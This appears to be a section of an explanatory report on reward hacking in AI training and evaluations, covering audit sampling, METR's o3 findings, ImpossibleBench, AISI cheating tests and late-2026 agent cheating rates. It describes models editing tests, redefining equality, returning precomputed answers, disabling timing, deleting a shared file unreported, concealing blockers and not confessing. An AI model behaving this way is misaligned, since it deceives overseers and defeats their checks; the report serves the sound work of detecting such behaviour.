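*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which answers to check first for cheating. During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and an answer is reinforced according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. In one coding task, each group had 16 answers, and a pass earned 3.5 points and a failure 0.5. If only one answer passes, and it does so by cheating, it beats the average by 2.8 points. If 15 answers pass, each beats the average by only 0.2. An unnoticed cheat therefore influences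 training most when few other answers pass, so the researchers checked the groups with the fewest passes first.

They also had to decide what reward to give a cheat that was caught. Suppose a group contains four cheats and twelve failures. Without a check, each cheat scores 2.25 points above the group's average. Giving the cheats 0.5, like any other failure, makes all 16 rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Giving them −2.5 puts each cheat 2.25 points below the average, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the check.

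At the start of the experiment, the model cheated in about 24% of its answers. The table covers 40 training steps in which the researchers checked about a third of all passes and used the heavier penalty.

| Which passes they checked | Answers that cheated in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Close to 0% |

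Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many checks as the random methods, because there were fewer passes to check once the cheating had stopped. A budget of 20% of passes still worked in both runs, but a budget of 10% failed almost completely, with the model cheating in 40% and 45% of its last answers.

The two methods made different use of what they caught, so these results conflict less than they seem to with the success of random checks in the digit experiment. Li and colleagues also found that random checks could suppress cheating if each check counted for more, to make up for the answers nobody checked. On their second task, the model was 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems with this method than when the groups with the fewest passes were checked first.

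Both studies used small models and assumed that the strong check was always right. Letting the model grade itself, with only occasional audits, is not an adequate substitute for the strong check. In one experiment IBM Research describes, when audits were rare, models that graded their own answers learned to claim success whether or not they were right.

### What the model knows about the mismatch

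A system given a faulty objective may not detect that the objective differs from its intended purpose. If it does, it may report the difference or exploit it. Different cases can produce the same bad score, so an auditor needs more than the score to tell them apart.

The boat in CoastRunners could not have noticed a mismatch because, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, it had no general knowledge of what the game's objects were or how people meant the game to be played. Language models have such knowledge but can still misread an instruction. In Ghosh's test with the leaked key, a longer instruction repeated the rule at the relevant step and explained that a search was not acceptable even if its output was filtered. None of the 24 agents given this instruction opened the forbidden file. Many of the earlier agents probably hadn't thought that a search counted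 as opening a file. If so, clarifying the instruction was the right fix.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found models that exploit scoring errors even though they seem able to tell that the user would not want this. It asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program o3 wrote found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that instead of computing its own. It also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly. When METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

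An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the model had considered the user's intention while it was working. But METR also told o3 in advance to solve another task the intended way or not to cheat, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the task was presented as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. Ignorance of what the user wanted doesn't explain that well. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably judged that its exploits were what users wanted, so the explanation may differ from task to task.

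METR's search also shows how much one method can miss. Where scores had no upper limit, its researchers read the runs with suspiciously high ones. On tasks with a maximum score of 1, an exploit looks the same as honest success, so they had another model read the transcripts. They compared the two methods on one set of runs by an older model. Both found the same two exploits, the search for high scores found one more, and the model found another two. If the methods miss exploits independently, the expected total is

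$\frac{3 \times 4}{2} = 6,$

one more than the five they found together. Both probably miss the subtlest exploits, so the true number could be higher.

Auditors can easily ask a model whether it did what the user wanted, and a confession can direct them to a fault, but newer models don't confess reliably. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined models trying to find hidden codes in simulated computer systems. When asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may make this worse. METR warns that the model could learn subtler exploits, a risk that also arises when graders accidentally read its reasoning.

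One of AISI's tasks was impossible because somebody had misconfigured it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. If the model had reported that the task seemed impossible, its report would have pointed straight to the error.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit faulty tests. It takes ordinary coding tasks and changes the tests so that no correct program can pass. One version changes a single expected output. If the description says that a function should double its input, a test might expect it to turn 2 into 5. The other version keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory one, so that the function has to turn 2 into both 4 and 5. The models are told that the description takes priority, so any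 pass shows that a model exploited the tests.

The altered output looks like a typing slip, and a model can recognise it only by comparing the test with the description, whereas the contradictory pair is visible from the tests alone. On larger tasks taken from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered output and 54% of those with a contradiction. On short programming problems with one altered output, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote programs that detected a particular test, counted how often the test had called them, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

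The cheating rate depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instruction asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests. No program can do both when the tests are wrong, so a pass under that instruction could be an honest, if unhelpful, choice between two demands, but a pass under the strict instruction is much harder to excuse.

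Models also cheated less when they had an easy way to report the problem. Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by submitting a short code to request human help. On the larger tasks with contradictions, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Such a report is better for the test's writer than an exploit because it can include what is wrong and where.

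Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Hiding the tests also makes errors harder to find, because a model can't report a mistake in a test it can't read. Giving models read-only access to the tests kept most of the benefit, although the models could still write programs that recognised particular tests.

Language models that read the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems and 42% to 65% on the larger tasks. The researchers could measure how much the models missed because they knew that every pass in this experiment was an exploit, but on ordinary tasks nobody knows in advance which passes are exploits.

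### Cheating and reporting in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives recent figures for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, one agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. The tracker gives these rates for four models released in November 2026:

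| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

Rates vary a lot with the task and with how closely people look. In AISI's tests in July 2026, they ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reported on 22 models that attempted 23 security tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed honestly only 26.1% of the time. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier audited the same benchmark and found cheating in 0.3% of logs. The 37.1% and 0.3% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of passes and the second a share of all logs, and the models differed.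 But NIST also warned that its tool could miss cases.

Agents may also cheat more in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, including agents that rarely cheated alone. A low cheating rate for single agents may therefore not hold for a team that shares its work.

Less cheating is good, but it also removes a source of evidence about faulty objectives. If a model exploits a certain loophole in 0.8% of runs, it takes 125 runs on average to see it once. The model can make up for this by reporting the fault, but progress on reporting is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, under the heading "Blocker Deception", that in two tests GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file,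 more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Additional instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Such omissions make lapses harder to find. A file may be missing because the person who wrote the task forgot to include it, and an agent that works around the gap without mentioning it leaves that person unaware of the lapse.

### When exploitation leaves no useful trace

A trace is useful only to someone who can tell an exploit from honest work. Without the honest score of 289 for comparison, the C compiler's score of 1,247 would have looked like a success. An auditor can prepare by collecting honest work before training begins. Before a grader is used, Ghosh requires it to give full marks to known honest solutions and no marks to a set of scripted cheats. Each new loophole found becomes another scripted cheat. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that a program that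 does nothing, or always gives the same answer, scores about zero.

These tests work well for faults that somebody can imagine, but not for a false belief that also shaped the honest solutions.

A system too weak to find a loophole leaves no trace of it. The system must find the exploit by chance and then repeat it often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could overwrite their own tests. Only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Six others had first been trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained the exploit, and two of them began cheating within 100 steps.

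Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a grader has a loophole, and that a weak model would find it a quarter of the time. After a clean training run, the chance of a loophole is still

$\frac{0.3 \times 0.75}{0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7} \approx 24\%.$

If a stronger model would exploit a loophole 95% of the time, a run with no sign of exploitation lowers the chance that one exists to about 2%. This holds only if the stronger model is inclined to exploit loopholes. A capable model that notices the loophole but does the work honestly and doesn't mention it leaves the same log as one that never noticed.

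An auditor can tell a capable model to attack the grader, rather than rely on the model being inclined to do so. Gupta and Joshi report that one such attacker succeeded on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks when given several attempts at each, and on 18.4% when given one. Success meant finding a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Attacks like this find false positives but not false negatives, which require a varied set of correct solutions to find.
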